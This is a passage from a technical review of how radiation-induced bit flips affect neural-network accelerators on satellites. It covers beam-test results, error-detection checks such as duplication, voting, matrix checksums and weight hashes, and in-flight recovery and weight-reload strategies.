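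The definition of an error probably matters more. Google's test stopped at any significant error in the output, while Memon and colleagues recorded only changes of class. They cite a neutron test by Agiakatsikas and colleagues, on a larger Zynq board, that reported both kinds of error. Of 5,985 runs of ResNet-50, 89 crashed, 46 gave the wrong class, and 2,886 gave slightly wrong scores but the same class. There were about 33 silent errors for every crash if every wrong score counts, but only about one for every two crashes if only wrong classes count.

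| Test | Silent error means | Silent | Detected | Silent errors per detected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | Significant output error | 8.8 a year | 3.4 a year | 2.6 |
| Google's TPU and host | Significant output error | 8.8 a year | 4.1 a year | 2.1 |
| Memon and colleagues, Zynq | Wrong class | 2 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Agiakatsikas and colleagues, Zynq | Any wrong score | 2,932 | 89 | 33 |
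| Agiakatsikas and colleagues, Zynq | Wrong class | 46 | 89 | 0.5 |
| Sabogal and colleagues, Zynq | Any change in the output | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The last row comes from another neutron test that Memon and colleagues cite. The computer in that test had error-correcting main memory and regularly repaired part of its FPGA configuration. These protections may have prevented some crashes that an unprotected board would have had.

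The Zynq network's share of silent errors was also lower because it spent little time classifying pictures. If both silent events came from faults that matter only during a calculation, continuous operation would raise their rate 17-fold, and silent events would outnumber interruptions by about 8 to 1. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because with two silent events out of nine, the true silent share could be anywhere from 3 to 60 per cent.

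Keeping the host computer out of the beam raises the ratio of silent errors to detected ones. In their vision-transformer tests, Coelho and colleagues put Google's small Coral TPUs in a neutron beam and left the Raspberry Pi computers that controlled them outside. The Coral's driver software runs on the host, so few faults in the beam could cause a crash, and silent errors far outnumbered detected ones. Only a small share of the silent errors changed the predicted class.

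This arrangement measures the accelerator well. Coelho and colleagues collected at least 100 events for each of four basic building blocks, enough to show that a transformer encoder with 16 attention heads (parallel attention calculations) had 2.5 times as many silent errors as a smaller one with 8. In orbit, though, radiation would also hit the Raspberry Pi host, so an engineer using the Coral results to plan a mission would have to add a separate estimate of crashes and any silent errors in the host.

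### When short runs miss a failure

A test can record hundreds of bit flips and still reveal little about rare failures. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested a spiking neural network, in which neurons exchange brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. It ran on a flash-based FPGA, so the team could study the network itself without configuration upsets.

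A fluence of 1.18×10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre flipped 492 bits in the memory that held the weights. This gives a cross section of 4.17×10⁻⁹ square centimetres for the whole memory, or 1.6×10⁻¹⁴ per bit, close to the typical value that Ma and Bloom give for commercial SRAM. The network used only about 4 per cent of the memory's bits, so about three flips an hour hit a bit it used.

In runs of about 20 minutes, the network's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits stayed at about 82 per cent. The team then ran six tests of about four hours each, in which the network continued to learn as it worked. In two of them, the accuracy suddenly collapsed.

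The short runs totaled about 14 hours and the long ones nearly 28. If these collapses occur at random and at the same average rate in both, the short runs had about a one in three chance of including none. An engineer who had seen only the short runs could easily have concluded that the network degrades gradually.

Nijsink and colleagues also simulated longer exposures by flipping weight bits at the rate they had measured. Accuracy mostly declined gradually in these simulations, so they suspect that the sudden collapses began in circuits outside the weight memory. If they are right, the cross section measured for the weights, although precise, could not be used to estimate how often these collapses occur.

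## Choosing checks that catch silent errors

A watchdog is a timer that resets a computer unless the running program restarts the timer at regular intervals. It detects crashes and hangs but not wrong answers. In the proton test that produced 39 wrong "bird" answers, the program kept running at its usual speed, so a watchdog would not have reset the computer.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues explain why neural networks often fail silently. Many programs use their data to decide which instruction comes next, so a wrong number can cause a crash or an endless loop. A neural network performs the same multiplications whatever the numbers are, so a wrong weight usually produces a wrong answer at the normal time.

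Faults in control circuits can also escape a watchdog. Tedeschi and colleagues injected 100,000 bit flips into the unprotected controller of NEureka, the accelerator they based their own design on. The flips that had an effect mostly caused wrong results rather than hangs. For example, a corrupted counter could make the accelerator end a step too early and continue running.

Memory alarms have a similar limitation. They don't detect errors that begin in a chip's logic, and many errors began there in the TPU test by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Memon and colleagues conclude from their own test that an accelerator run by Linux needs checks on the content of its output.

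### Running twice and comparing

The simplest content check is to do the calculation twice and compare the results. With integer arithmetic, two fault-free runs give identical outputs, so any difference means a fault occurred. Floating-point results can vary slightly if the hardware adds numbers in a different order, so the comparison may need a tolerance.

Running a network twice on the same hardware doubles the time and energy. It catches a wrong value in a register, because the hardware will have overwritten that value by the second run. But it misses any fault that lasts through both runs. If a corrupted weight caused the "bird" answers, classifying each picture twice would have given "bird" twice. To catch such a fault, the second run needs its own copy of the weights.

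Safe-NEureka, an accelerator designed by Tedeschi and colleagues, lets a satellite duplicate its calculations only when the task justifies the extra computation. Its 16 processing elements form two halves. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of a picture. In redundancy mode, they do the same work one clock cycle apart, so a single disturbance is less likely to corrupt both in the same way. A checker compares the two results before they leave the accelerator. If they differ, the accelerator recalculates that part of the picture. The design also has three copies of its small controller and error-correcting codes (ECC) on the connection to memory.

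| | Performance mode | Redundancy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of throughput | 5% | 48% |
| Loss of energy efficiency | 11% | 53% |
| Time for one picture, ResNet-8 | 0.94 ms | 1.83 ms |

The losses are relative to the original NEureka on one typical layer. The extra circuits make the accelerator 15 per cent larger. In simulations with 100,000 faults each, 6.5 to 7.6 per cent of the faults in the original accelerator led to a wrong result. In redundancy mode, only 0.20 to 0.25 per cent did, and these were in the voting and ECC circuits. Some faults still made the accelerator hang, so Tedeschi and colleagues suggest adding a watchdog.

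However, both halves receive the same weights. If a bit in a weight flipped in an unprotected external memory before the computer copied the weight to the accelerator, both halves would produce the same wrong result. The simulated faults were all inside the accelerator, so the measured improvement does not cover this case.

### Voting among three copies

When two copies disagree, the computer cannot tell which is right. With three copies, it can take the majority answer and continue without repeating the calculation, which helps when a decision is urgent.

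*Trikarenos* (2024) reports a proton test of a small processor whose three cores run the same program in step. The processor received 2.91×10¹² protons per square centimetre, about 8,000 years' worth at the earlier example's rate of a million a day. The voting circuit intervened 11 times. The processor crashed only once, apparently because of a debugging circuit the designers had left unprotected.

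In *From Components to Architecture*, Rogenmoser and Benini protect a similar processor with a mixture of methods that increases its area to 2.71 times the original, compared with 3.48 times for full triplication. They report that this mixture covers more than 99.9 per cent of faults. The protections overlap, so the check on the chip's internal connections can detect a fault in a voter.

Engineers cannot add voting circuits to a commercial processor, but they can do the voting in software. *Shields Up! Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space*, by Wang, Myint and colleagues, describes Radshield, which runs three copies of a calculation on separate processor cores. The cores often share a cache, and a bit flip there can give all three copies the same wrong data, so they produce the same wrong answer. On one phone processor, simple parallel voting left about a quarter of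 the chip's area unprotected for this reason. Radshield schedules the copies so that they do not use the same cached data, clears the cache between groups of calculations, and gives each copy its own version of data they all need, such as a network's weights.

Radshield finished an image-matching program in 1,019 seconds, while running the program three times in sequence took 2,514 seconds. Across five kinds of program, Radshield took 7 to 77 per cent longer than simple parallel voting. But on a neural network, it used more energy than three runs in sequence because the network required more cache clearing.

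The evidence that Radshield prevents silent errors is still limited. Three of 20 fault injections without protection caused silent errors, and none of 20 with Radshield did. With so few trials, the true rate of silent errors under Radshield could still be as high as 14 per cent. The injection tool also could not put faults in the cache, the part of the computer that Radshield's scheduling protects. Radshield's voting runs on a Mars rover's secondary computer, but it had not detected a radiation error there when the paper appeared.

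A bit flip in the final answer after the vote also goes undetected, as in the triplicated GPU programs that Yang and colleagues tested. One remedy is to have each copy attach a checksum to its answer as soon as the answer is ready, and have the next program verify the checksum before using the answer.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking a multiplication takes much less computation than repeating it. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984, does this by calculating the sums of the product's rows and columns in two ways and comparing the results.

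If a layer's activation matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and its weight matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

For the column check, the computer adds up the columns of the activations, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies these sums by the weights:

4×5 + 6×7 = 62 and 4×6 + 6×8 = 72

These should equal the column sums of the product, 19 + 43 and 22 + 50, and they do. For the row check, it adds up the rows of the weights, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies the activations by these sums:

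1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93

These match 19 + 22 and 43 + 50. Now a particle flips the bit worth 16 in the 43, changing it to 59.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 59 | 50 | 109 | 93 |
| Actual column sum | 78 | 72 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 1 are both 16 too high, so the error is where they cross. Subtracting 16 from 59 restores the correct value.

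The larger the tables, the smaller the share of extra computation the checks add. Multiplying two 256-by-256 tables takes 16.8 million multiplications, and the two checks add 131,000, or less than 1 per cent. Multiplying two 16-by-16 tables takes 4,096, and the checks add 512, or 12.5 per cent.

Accelerators often divide large tables into small tiles, which makes the checks add more computation relative to the work they check. *TR-ABFT* (Hua, Bai and colleagues) adapts the method to spaceborne processors that use 8-bit integers. Its checks run on the existing array, so they need no new circuits. With a 16-by-16 array, they add 6.37 to 24.61 per cent to the computation for a set of image classifiers and object detectors. The lower figure is close to the 6.25 per cent that one extra row for every 16 would add.

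The sums can be too large for an 8-bit array to process directly, so one solution in TR-ABFT is to keep only the remainder after division by 239. No two flips at different positions in a 32-bit number can change it by a multiple of 239, so the check detects all such pairs. With a divisor of 255, it would miss a pair of flips that added 256 and subtracted 1, because the result would change by 255 and the remainder would stay the same. TR-ABFT detects errors but does not correct them.

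Hardware support can reduce the overhead further. Cora, Vacca and colleagues present RePAIR, an aircraft and spacecraft computer with a systolic array similar to Google's. Its checksum mode adds three clock cycles to each matrix multiplication, and a second mode without checksums has no overhead.

Integer checksums are exact, but floating-point checksums need a threshold because rounding can make the two sums differ even without a fault. Granat, Wagstaff and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested such thresholds in 2009 in *Simulating and Detecting Radiation-Induced Errors for Onboard Machine Learning*. They used a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to tell the letters A and B apart while a program flipped bits in its memory. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, the matrix checksum detected 70 per cent of the runs with wrong answers. A lower threshold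 raised detection to 90 per cent but also caused alarms in 58 per cent of the runs with correct answers.

Real but harmless bit flips probably triggered some of those alarms, because every run contained flips and Granat and colleagues counted an alarm as false whenever the final answer was still correct. In 2022, JPL planned a four-month project to test whether ABFT could handle bit flips in neural networks on a commercial Snapdragon chip.

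### What matrix checksums miss

A checksum tests only the multiplication, so it can pass when the numbers being multiplied are already wrong. Suppose a flip changes the weight 7 to 15 before the multiplication. The rows of the product become 35, 22 and 75, 50. The predicted sum for the first column is 4×5 + 6×15 = 110, which matches 35 + 75. The row check passes too. For this reason, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, consider such methods unsuitable for protecting a network's stored parameters.

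Calculating the weights' row sums before launch lets the row check detect a weight that is corrupted later. The stored sums are 11 and 15, so the check still predicts 41 and 93, but the rows of the corrupted product add up to 57 and 125. The sums will keep disagreeing until the satellite repairs the weight, except on pictures where the activations that multiply it are zero. The check still cannot detect an activation that was wrong before the multiplication.

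The checks also do not cover the steps between multiplications, such as ReLU and pooling. In an 8-bit accelerator, the check must run before the hardware rounds and clips the sums, because rounding breaks the equality between the two calculations. Granat and colleagues devised a separate check for exponentials, based on the rule that the exponential of a sum equals the product of the exponentials. It performed worse than the matrix check. When it detected 90 per cent of the wrong runs, it also raised alarms in 90 per cent of the correct ones.

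Correcting an error is riskier than detecting it. If a fault adds 16 to both the 19 and the 50 in the original product, every row and column sum is 16 too high. Adding 16 to the 22 and the 43 instead would produce the same sums. A program that guessed wrong and subtracted 16 from those two numbers would leave the rows 35, 6 and 27, 66, where all four numbers are wrong but every checksum passes.

Coelho and colleagues found rectangular error patterns in TPUs, which are hard to correct from row and column sums. An 8-by-8 block contains 64 unknown errors but affects only eight row sums and eight column sums, too few to determine each error. Errors confined to one row are easier to correct, because each column sum gives the size of one error. When errors span several rows and several columns, the computer should repeat the calculation.

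Repeating every faulty calculation can require a lot of extra computation. *ApproxABFT* (2023) warns that the overhead of checksum protection can rise sharply at high error rates, and proposes starting recovery only when the error is large. This seems reasonable for a neural network, which often tolerates small errors, but the engineer has to test how large an error each layer can tolerate.

### Limits on activation values

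Another check that takes little computation uses the normal range of a layer's activations. The engineer runs the network on sample pictures, records the largest activation in each layer, and uses that value as the layer's limit. Tedeschi and colleagues describe two designs of this kind. Ranger cuts values outside the limits in selected layers, and FT-ClipAct replaces the activation functions with versions that have an upper limit. In their 2017 study of accelerators, Li and colleagues proposed raising an alarm when a value falls outside the limits.

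Wang, Qiu and colleagues developed a network design for satellites called RedNet, which replaces ReLU with this function:

output = log(x + 1) if 0 < x ≤ θ, otherwise 0

The limit θ is the largest value the layer produced on part of the training data. The logarithm also reduces errors that stay below the limit. If a fault raises x from 10 to 100, the output rises only from 2.4 to 4.6.

RedNet can also stop early when its answer has a high confidence score, so easy pictures skip the later layers and any faults in them. In tests with emulated memory faults on the type of computer aboard the Chaohu-1 satellite, RedNet reduced the effect of bit flips almost to zero. It also ran 8.4 to 33 per cent faster than an ordinary network because it skipped layers. However, the engineer has to train the network with the new functions and exits.

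Range limits work best against flips that make a number enormous, such as a flip in the top exponent bit. They miss errors that stay within the normal range and errors that make a value too small. An upper limit would not have detected one flip in the earlier cloud-detector example, which lowered a cloudy picture's score from 42 to −86 and changed the answer. Limits probably add less protection to 8-bit networks, whose format already restricts the range. Limits may also alter a correct result when an unusual picture produces a larger activation than any sample picture did.

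### Known-answer inputs

The satellite can also store a test picture with the network's fault-free scores, classify it from time to time, and compare the new scores with the stored ones. Running this test once for every 100 ordinary pictures takes about 1 per cent of the computing time. If a lasting fault changes the test picture's scores, the satellite will detect it within 100 pictures.

The test should compare all the scores, because a faulty network can still choose the right class, as the one in the proton test would have done for a test picture of a bird. A single picture can also miss a wrong weight if the network multiplies that weight by zero when processing it, so the satellite should store several varied pictures.

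Known-answer inputs rarely catch a fault that affects only one inference. With one test per 100 pictures, about 99 per cent of such faults would occur while the network is processing an ordinary picture. Known-answer inputs are more useful for lasting faults, such as a corrupted FPGA configuration, which a hash of the weights cannot detect.

Some accelerators can run smaller tests of their own circuits. RePAIR tests its array for structural faults during inference. Tedeschi and colleagues describe another design that gives idle processing elements preset calculations and replaces the output of a faulty element with zero. They note that if a network keeps all the elements busy, the accelerator has to slow down to make time for these tests.

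### Hashes of stored weights

A hash is a short number calculated from a file so that almost any change to the file changes the number. The engineer calculates the hash of the weights on the ground, and the satellite recalculates it at intervals to check for changes. CRC-32, a common 32-bit check, detects any single-bit flip and misses only about one in 4 billion random corruptions.

At a reading speed of one gigabyte per second, hashing the example network's 25 megabytes takes 25 milliseconds. If the check ran every hour, a flipped weight would go undetected for half an hour on average. The hash should also cover the accelerator's instructions, which took up nearly as much memory as the weights on the Zynq board. Giving every 4-kilobyte block its own 4-byte hash uses 0.1 per cent more memory and shows which block to replace.

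Correcting errors in software takes far more memory than detecting them. In an example from Wang, Qiu and colleagues, a code that repairs one wrong bit in each byte needs five extra bits per byte, or 62.5 per cent more memory. A satellite that has a clean copy of the weights in storage can avoid using this extra memory. Cano-Páez and colleagues describe methods that take no extra memory because they store check bits in the least important bits of each weight, but they object that a designer with little memory would already have removed those bits.

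A hash detects harmless flips as well as harmful ones. If 0.25 per cent of flips are harmful, as in the earlier estimate, the hash will raise about 400 alarms for each harmful flip. At 2 upsets a day, this is a minor burden because replacing a 4-kilobyte block is quick.

The main weakness of a hash is that it checks only the copy of the weights that the computer reads. If a weight flips after the accelerator has loaded it into its own memory, the hash of the original will still be correct.

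### A second network that watches the first

ESupNNet uses a small second network to check whether the first one's scores look normal. In an example from Cano-Páez and colleagues, a bit flip made a network misread a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the score for "6" is usually the lowest of the ten, but here it was among the highest. The second network learns such patterns from the scores of networks with and without bit flips.

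A second neural network can check a classifier's answers for errors. In tests on five image classifiers with single bit flips in the weights and biases, this second network detected 91 to 95 per cent of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 2.6 to 12 per cent of the correct ones. It had at most about 1 per cent as many parameters as the classifier, which needed no changes or retraining.

The test used only pictures that the classifiers labelled correctly without faults. In orbit, a classifier will also make ordinary mistakes, and the results do not show how often these would cause an alarm. The second network receives only the final scores, so it cannot detect a fault that produces a normal-looking pattern for the wrong class. The test of multiple flips excluded those that produced infinite values or NaNs, since a simple filter can catch them.

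### When most alarms are false

A check can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Google's beam test suggests that one inference in about 3 million is silently wrong. If a check raises a false alarm once in 10,000 inferences, then in 3 million inferences:

false alarms = 3,000,000 / 10,000 = 300

true alarms = 1 at most

At one inference a second, there would be almost nine alarms a day, but only about one every five weeks would be real. ESupNNet's best false-alarm rate, 2.6 per cent, would produce about 80,000 false alarms for each true one.

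This problem mainly affects checks that judge whether a value looks normal, such as range alarms and second networks. A mismatch between hashes, integer checksums or two integer runs always means a fault occurred in the computer, although the fault may have been harmless.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the satellite does after each one. If it repeats the inference, 300 false alarms in every 3 million inferences add only 0.01 per cent to the computing time. A one-minute reboot after every alarm would take almost nine minutes a day, and an unnecessary halt during a manoeuvre could be dangerous.

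Repeating the inference can also help identify false alarms. The second run usually gives a different answer if a brief fault affected the first, and gives the same answer if the alarm was false. However, the answer also stays the same when a weight is wrong, so the satellite needs to check the weights before the second run, or it may dismiss a lasting fault as a false alarm.

For lasting faults, the satellite can wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms are independent and occur on 2.6 per cent of pictures, three in a row happen about once in 59,000 pictures. At one picture a second, the satellite would then react to one or two false alarms a day instead of about 2,200. False alarms would probably cluster, though, because consecutive pictures resemble each other. If a fault made every answer wrong and the check caught 95 per cent of them, the first three wrong answers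 would all raise alarms about 87 per cent of the time. A fault that changed only an occasional answer would rarely cause three alarms in a row.

An alarm is also more likely to be real where radiation is stronger. If silent errors followed SeaStar's upset pattern, the example check would raise about 19 false alarms per true alarm in the South Atlantic Anomaly and about 1,400 per true alarm elsewhere. A satellite could respond to every alarm inside the anomaly and only to repeated alarms outside it. The survey *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends adjusting replication and voting to the radiation risk along the orbit.

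The threshold should also reflect how much damage a missed fault can do. Radshield includes a detector for latch-up, which can destroy a processor within about five minutes. Wang, Myint and colleagues chose a threshold that they expect to cause one unnecessary reboot every 22 hours. The satellite operators they spoke to considered this acceptable for most missions, because the alternative was losing the computer.

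### Protecting everything or only what matters

Engineers disagree about how much of a satellite's computing to protect. Wang, Qiu and colleagues argue that protecting every bit equally wastes power and memory, because many flips do not change a network's answer. In their version of ResNet-50, the sensitive bits were mainly in the first few layers and some middle ones.

Wang, Myint and colleagues agree that protection designed for one application is more efficient, but they object that it takes developers a long time to build and covers only one kind of program. A satellite may also need to encrypt and compress data and to navigate. Converting programs that ran three times in sequence to use Radshield instead took only six to nine extra lines of code per program.

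The evidence does not settle the dispute. RedNet's tests covered faults in memory but not in arithmetic or control circuits. Radshield covers those circuits while a program is calculating, but it leaves the Linux kernel unprotected and saved no energy on neural networks. The case for specialised protection is stronger for a satellite that runs little besides one network.

Chip designers can also protect only the most sensitive circuits, an approach called selective hardening. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 2 million faults for each of three networks on a small commercial accelerator. The strictest car-safety level allows fewer than 10 failures per billion hours for a whole chip, and no unprotected version of the accelerator met its share of that limit. Duplicating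 the whole accelerator would have doubled its area, but the researchers met the limit with 38 per cent more area. They duplicated two blocks, one that directs the flow of data and one that decodes the weights, and used sturdier flip-flops in two others.

Selective hardening can fail if the satellite later runs a different network, since Tyagi and colleagues found that the relative sensitivity of the blocks changed with the network. Even hardened flip-flops can capture a false pulse from nearby logic. The 38 per cent figure applies to cars and assumes that the memories have their own protection, so a satellite designer would need to repeat the calculation with the upset rates for the orbit.

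*AI Infrastructure in Space* suggests deciding for each function whether it needs hardened hardware or can run on a commercial accelerator with extra checks. For a cloud detector, checking hashes of the weights and running a few test images with known answers takes little compute and catches most lasting faults, and an occasional wrong answer from a brief fault is tolerable. A collision-avoidance network is also worth running twice on each input, with a separate copy of the weights for each run.

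The table shows which checks suit each type of fault.

| Location of the fault | Checks that can detect it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in main memory | Hash, checksum with stored weight sums, known-answer input, second network | Second run with the same weights, checksum with newly calculated sums |
| Accelerator instructions in memory | Hash that covers the instructions, known-answer input | Hash of the weights alone |
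| Activation waiting for the next layer | Second run, voting, range limit if the error is large | Hash, matrix checksum |
| Register or arithmetic unit, for one calculation | Second run, voting, matrix checksum | Hash, most known-answer tests |
| FPGA configuration or a stuck circuit | Known-answer input, copy on separate hardware | Second run on the same hardware, hash of the weights |
| Cache shared by several cores | Voting with separate data for each copy | Voting with shared data |
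| Final answer after the vote | Checksum attached before the vote and tested by the next program | The vote itself |
| Program that has crashed or hung | Watchdog | Checks that run inside the same program |

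## Recovering in flight

Many satellites in low orbit are in contact with the ground for only a few minutes at a time, so their flight software usually has to select a repair on its own after an alarm. This software recovers well from crashes and hangs, but it is much less able to handle a neural network that keeps running and gives wrong answers.

### How spacecraft handle faults

Engineers divide fault handling into detection, isolation and recovery. The flight software detects faults by comparing temperatures, voltages and currents with fixed limits, and by checking that every program regularly sends a short heartbeat signal. It isolates a fault by cutting the power to the failed part or switching to a spare. To recover, it usually tries the mildest remedy first, such as repeating a command. If that fails, it restarts the program, reboots the computer or turns the power off and on.

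If these steps fail, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its normal work, points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps its radio on and waits for instructions. Safe mode can last for days, because operators want to understand the fault before they resume the mission.

This approach works for a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), because crashes and hangs stop the heartbeat and memory errors raise an alarm. Silent data corruption (SDC) neither stops the heartbeat nor raises an alarm. If a fault changes a picture's label to "cloudy", the storage program accepts the label, which is valid for any picture, and deletes the picture. *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed limits often miss subtle or unfamiliar faults even in ordinary satellite equipment.

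A silent error can also cause an alarm later, in a different part of the satellite. If a wrong navigation estimate turns the solar panels away from the Sun, the first alarm may come from the battery. The flight software would then treat the problem as a power fault, and the corrupted weight might still be in memory when the satellite resumed normal operation.

### When a reset does more harm than a wrong answer

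A reset is worthwhile if:

chance that the alarm is real × harm from further wrong answers > harm from the reset

The example check in the previous section raised about 300 false alarms for every real one. Resetting the computer after every alarm makes sense only if the wrong answers from one real fault would do more than about 300 times as much harm as one reset.

For a cloud filter, a reset does little harm. If the satellite has room to store its pictures, a one-minute reboot delays the processing of 60 of them. A lasting fault that labelled every picture cloudy could permanently delete hours of data.

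For collision avoidance, the harm from a reset depends on how much time is left. Tracking from the ground often gives operators days of warning, so a satellite planning tomorrow's manoeuvre can reboot and calculate it again. But suppose an onboard sensor detects an object 1,000 kilometres away, approaching at 10 kilometres per second. A small thruster that accelerates the satellite at 0.01 metres per second squared could move it 50 metres in the remaining 100 seconds, but only 8 metres after a one-minute reboot. If the fault alarm was probably false, the satellite should act on the answer it has, or repeat the calculation if that takes only milliseconds.

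A lander cannot enter safe mode during its final descent, and a one-minute reboot would probably destroy it. One wrong position estimate may do less harm, because the software can compare it with readings from other sensors and ignore it. A second computer running in parallel can take over without a reboot.

Accepting a wrong value can be just as fatal. In 2016, the European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars after a rotation sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. The navigation software calculated that the lander was below ground, so it released the parachute early and fired the braking engines only briefly, at a height of about 3.7 kilometres. A flipped bit in an altitude estimate could have the same effect, although radiation did not cause this crash. A check that rejects impossible altitudes would guard against both kinds of error.

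### Matching the repair to the fault

The right repair depends on the fault's persistence, which is how long the corrupted state goes on producing wrong outputs.

| What the particle corrupted | How long the fault lasts | Mildest repair likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Activation or arithmetic register | Usually one inference | Run the inference again |
| Weight or accelerator instruction in memory | Until something rewrites it | Reload the damaged block |
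| Copy of a weight inside the accelerator | Until the accelerator loads it again | Clear the accelerator's memory and reload |
| FPGA configuration | Until something rewrites it | Rewrite the configuration, then reset the circuit |
| Counter or control setting | Often until a reset | Reset the accelerator |
| State of Linux or a driver | Until a restart | Restart the program or reboot |
| Locked-up storage controller | Sometimes until the power goes off | Turn the power off and on |

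An FPGA may need both a configuration rewrite and a reset. Rewriting the configuration restores the wiring but not the numbers in the registers, so a counter that has reached an impossible value can leave the circuit stuck. A reset alone also fails because the circuit restarts with the same wrong wiring.

An alarm often does not show which fault caused it. The satellite can first run the same picture again, with a third run to settle which answer is right if the first two differ. If the first two agree, it can check the hashes of the weights, reload any damaged block and classify a stored test picture. If the test picture's scores are wrong, it can move on to the stronger repairs, repeating the test after each one.

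The satellite should limit how many times it tries to reboot the computer, because endless reboots drain the battery. If the computer repeatedly fails to boot, as the Zynq board did in the proton beam, the satellite should eventually leave the network off and wait for its operators.

Repairing a network does not correct the answers it has already given. Every answer since the last successful check is suspect, so a satellite should delay any action it cannot undo. A cloud filter that checks its weights every 10 minutes could mark pictures for deletion and delete them only after the next check succeeds. At one picture a second, this requires storage for about 600 extra pictures.

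### How often to reload the weights

Some satellites may have no check that can detect a wrong weight, but they can still reload the weights on a schedule. Suppose the example network of 25 million weights runs once a second, and a particle flips one of its bits at a random time. On average, the flip happens halfway between two reloads. If the satellite reloads the weights every T seconds, then:

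average number of inferences on corrupted weights = T / 2

With a reload every 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds, the average is 43,200 inferences. With a reload every 10 minutes, it is 300.

At 2 upsets a day, about 57 per cent of inferences would use at least one corrupted weight if the weights were reloaded daily, compared with 0.7 per cent if they were reloaded every 10 minutes. Most of these inferences would still give the right answer, because few flips are harmful. At the earlier estimate of one harmful flip every 200 days, the network would have a harmful flip 0.25 per cent of the time with daily reloads and 0.0017 per cent of the time with 10-minute reloads.

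Frequent reloads also use computing time and energy. Reading 25 megabytes at 100 megabytes per second takes a quarter of a second, or 0.04 per cent of the computing time if the satellite reloads every 10 minutes. If each reload requires a one-minute reboot, the same schedule uses 10 per cent of the time and roughly 10 per cent of the computer's energy. A daily reboot uses only 0.07 per cent of the time.

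If a second of downtime is as bad as a second with a harmful flip, the best interval is:

T = √(2 × downtime per reload × average time between harmful flips)

For the example network, this gives a best interval of 49 minutes when a reload takes a quarter of a second and about 13 hours when it takes a minute. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as a missing one, the intervals shrink by a factor of ten, to about 5 minutes and 76 minutes. The estimated upset rate may be wrong by a factor of ten, but this changes the best interval by only about a factor of three, because the interval depends on the square root of the rate.

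A satellite with 25 megabytes of spare memory can avoid nearly all the downtime. It loads a new copy of the weights while the network runs on the old one, checks the new copy's hash, and switches to it between two inferences. The accelerator also has to discard any old weights in its own memory.

### Protecting the stored copy

A reload from a damaged copy replaces good weights with bad ones, and later reloads repeat the error, so the satellite should check the copy's hash before using it. If the hash is wrong, the satellite should read the copy again before rejecting it, in case a particle disturbed only the reading. Writing the copy once and then locking it is safest, because flash memory is most vulnerable during writing.

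A second copy should be stored on a separate chip with its own controller, so that if one controller locks up, as happened in the Linux proton test, the other copy can still be read.

When operators upload a new network, the satellite should keep the old one until the new one has passed its tests. *AI Infrastructure in Space* describes SateLight, a system that updates software on the satellite BUPT-2 and can restore the previous version. SateLight sends only the differences between versions, which cut the average transmission time by 57 per cent, and all its updates arrived correctly.

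### Scrubbing memory

Scrubbing rewrites memory with data corrected by the error-correcting code (ECC), so it needs no stored copy. Some controllers scrub only the words that a program reads, which can leave a rarely used word uncorrected for months. Others also work through the whole memory while the computer is idle.

In the example network's protected memory, daily scrubbing would reduce the expected number of double errors over five years from 2.7 to about 0.0015.

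Scrubbing cannot repair a wrong value that a program has written. If a fault in the arithmetic produces a wrong activation, the memory calculates check bits for it, and the scrubber finds nothing to correct.

The scrubber can also fail. In a neutron test of an FPGA design called RECON, the test equipment power-cycled a board whenever the board reported that its configuration scrubber had stopped working. A satellite should monitor its scrubber in the same way.

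### Changing protection with the radiation level

Many satellites pass through strong radiation for only a small part of each orbit, so constant protection wastes computing power. *Reconfigurable Framework for Resilient Semantic Segmentation for Space Applications* (Sabogal, George and Crum, 2021) describes RECON, a framework designed to adjust its protection during flight. RECON runs SegNet, a network that labels every pixel in an image, for example as road, building or tree.

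RECON separates the circuits that control the accelerator from those that do the arithmetic. A hang in the control circuits can take a full reset to clear, so RECON always runs three copies of them and takes a majority vote. This reduced the number of configuration bits that could cause a hang from about 117,000 to 2,100. It also made the control circuits three to five times larger and lowered energy efficiency by 10 per cent.

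The satellite can repair the arithmetic circuits quickly, so RECON switches between a fast, unprotected version of them and a slower version with three copies. It switches by rewriting one region of the FPGA while the rest keeps running. A radiation sensor or a prediction for the orbit can trigger the switch.

Sabogal and colleagues modelled RECON in three orbits. The table gives their results for the orbit of Jason-3, an ocean-monitoring satellite. Unavailable time includes periods when the network runs but its output is badly wrong.

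| Arithmetic circuits | Images per second | Failures | Unavailable time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unprotected | 15.4 | 9.7 a day | 50 hours |
| Always triplicated | 6.1 | One every 57 days | 6 minutes |
| Switching between the two | 10.7 | One every 6 days | 52 minutes |

Switching made RECON 75 per cent faster than constant triplication while keeping it available 99.99 per cent of the time. Across the three orbits, adaptive versions processed 1.4 to 2.9 times as many images as the best fixed version that met the same availability target. The method helps little in geostationary orbit, where the everyday radiation level hardly changes.

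The modelled failure rates may be too low for the triplicated circuits. In the neutron test, triplication reduced critical errors per neutron by a factor of 4.9 on one type of board, but the team's fault-injection results for similar circuits imply a factor of about 15. Sabogal and colleagues point out that a beam can cause faults that their injection could not reproduce, such as several flips at once or errors in the processor. The beam test also used fixed versions of the circuits, so it did not test switching between them under radiation.

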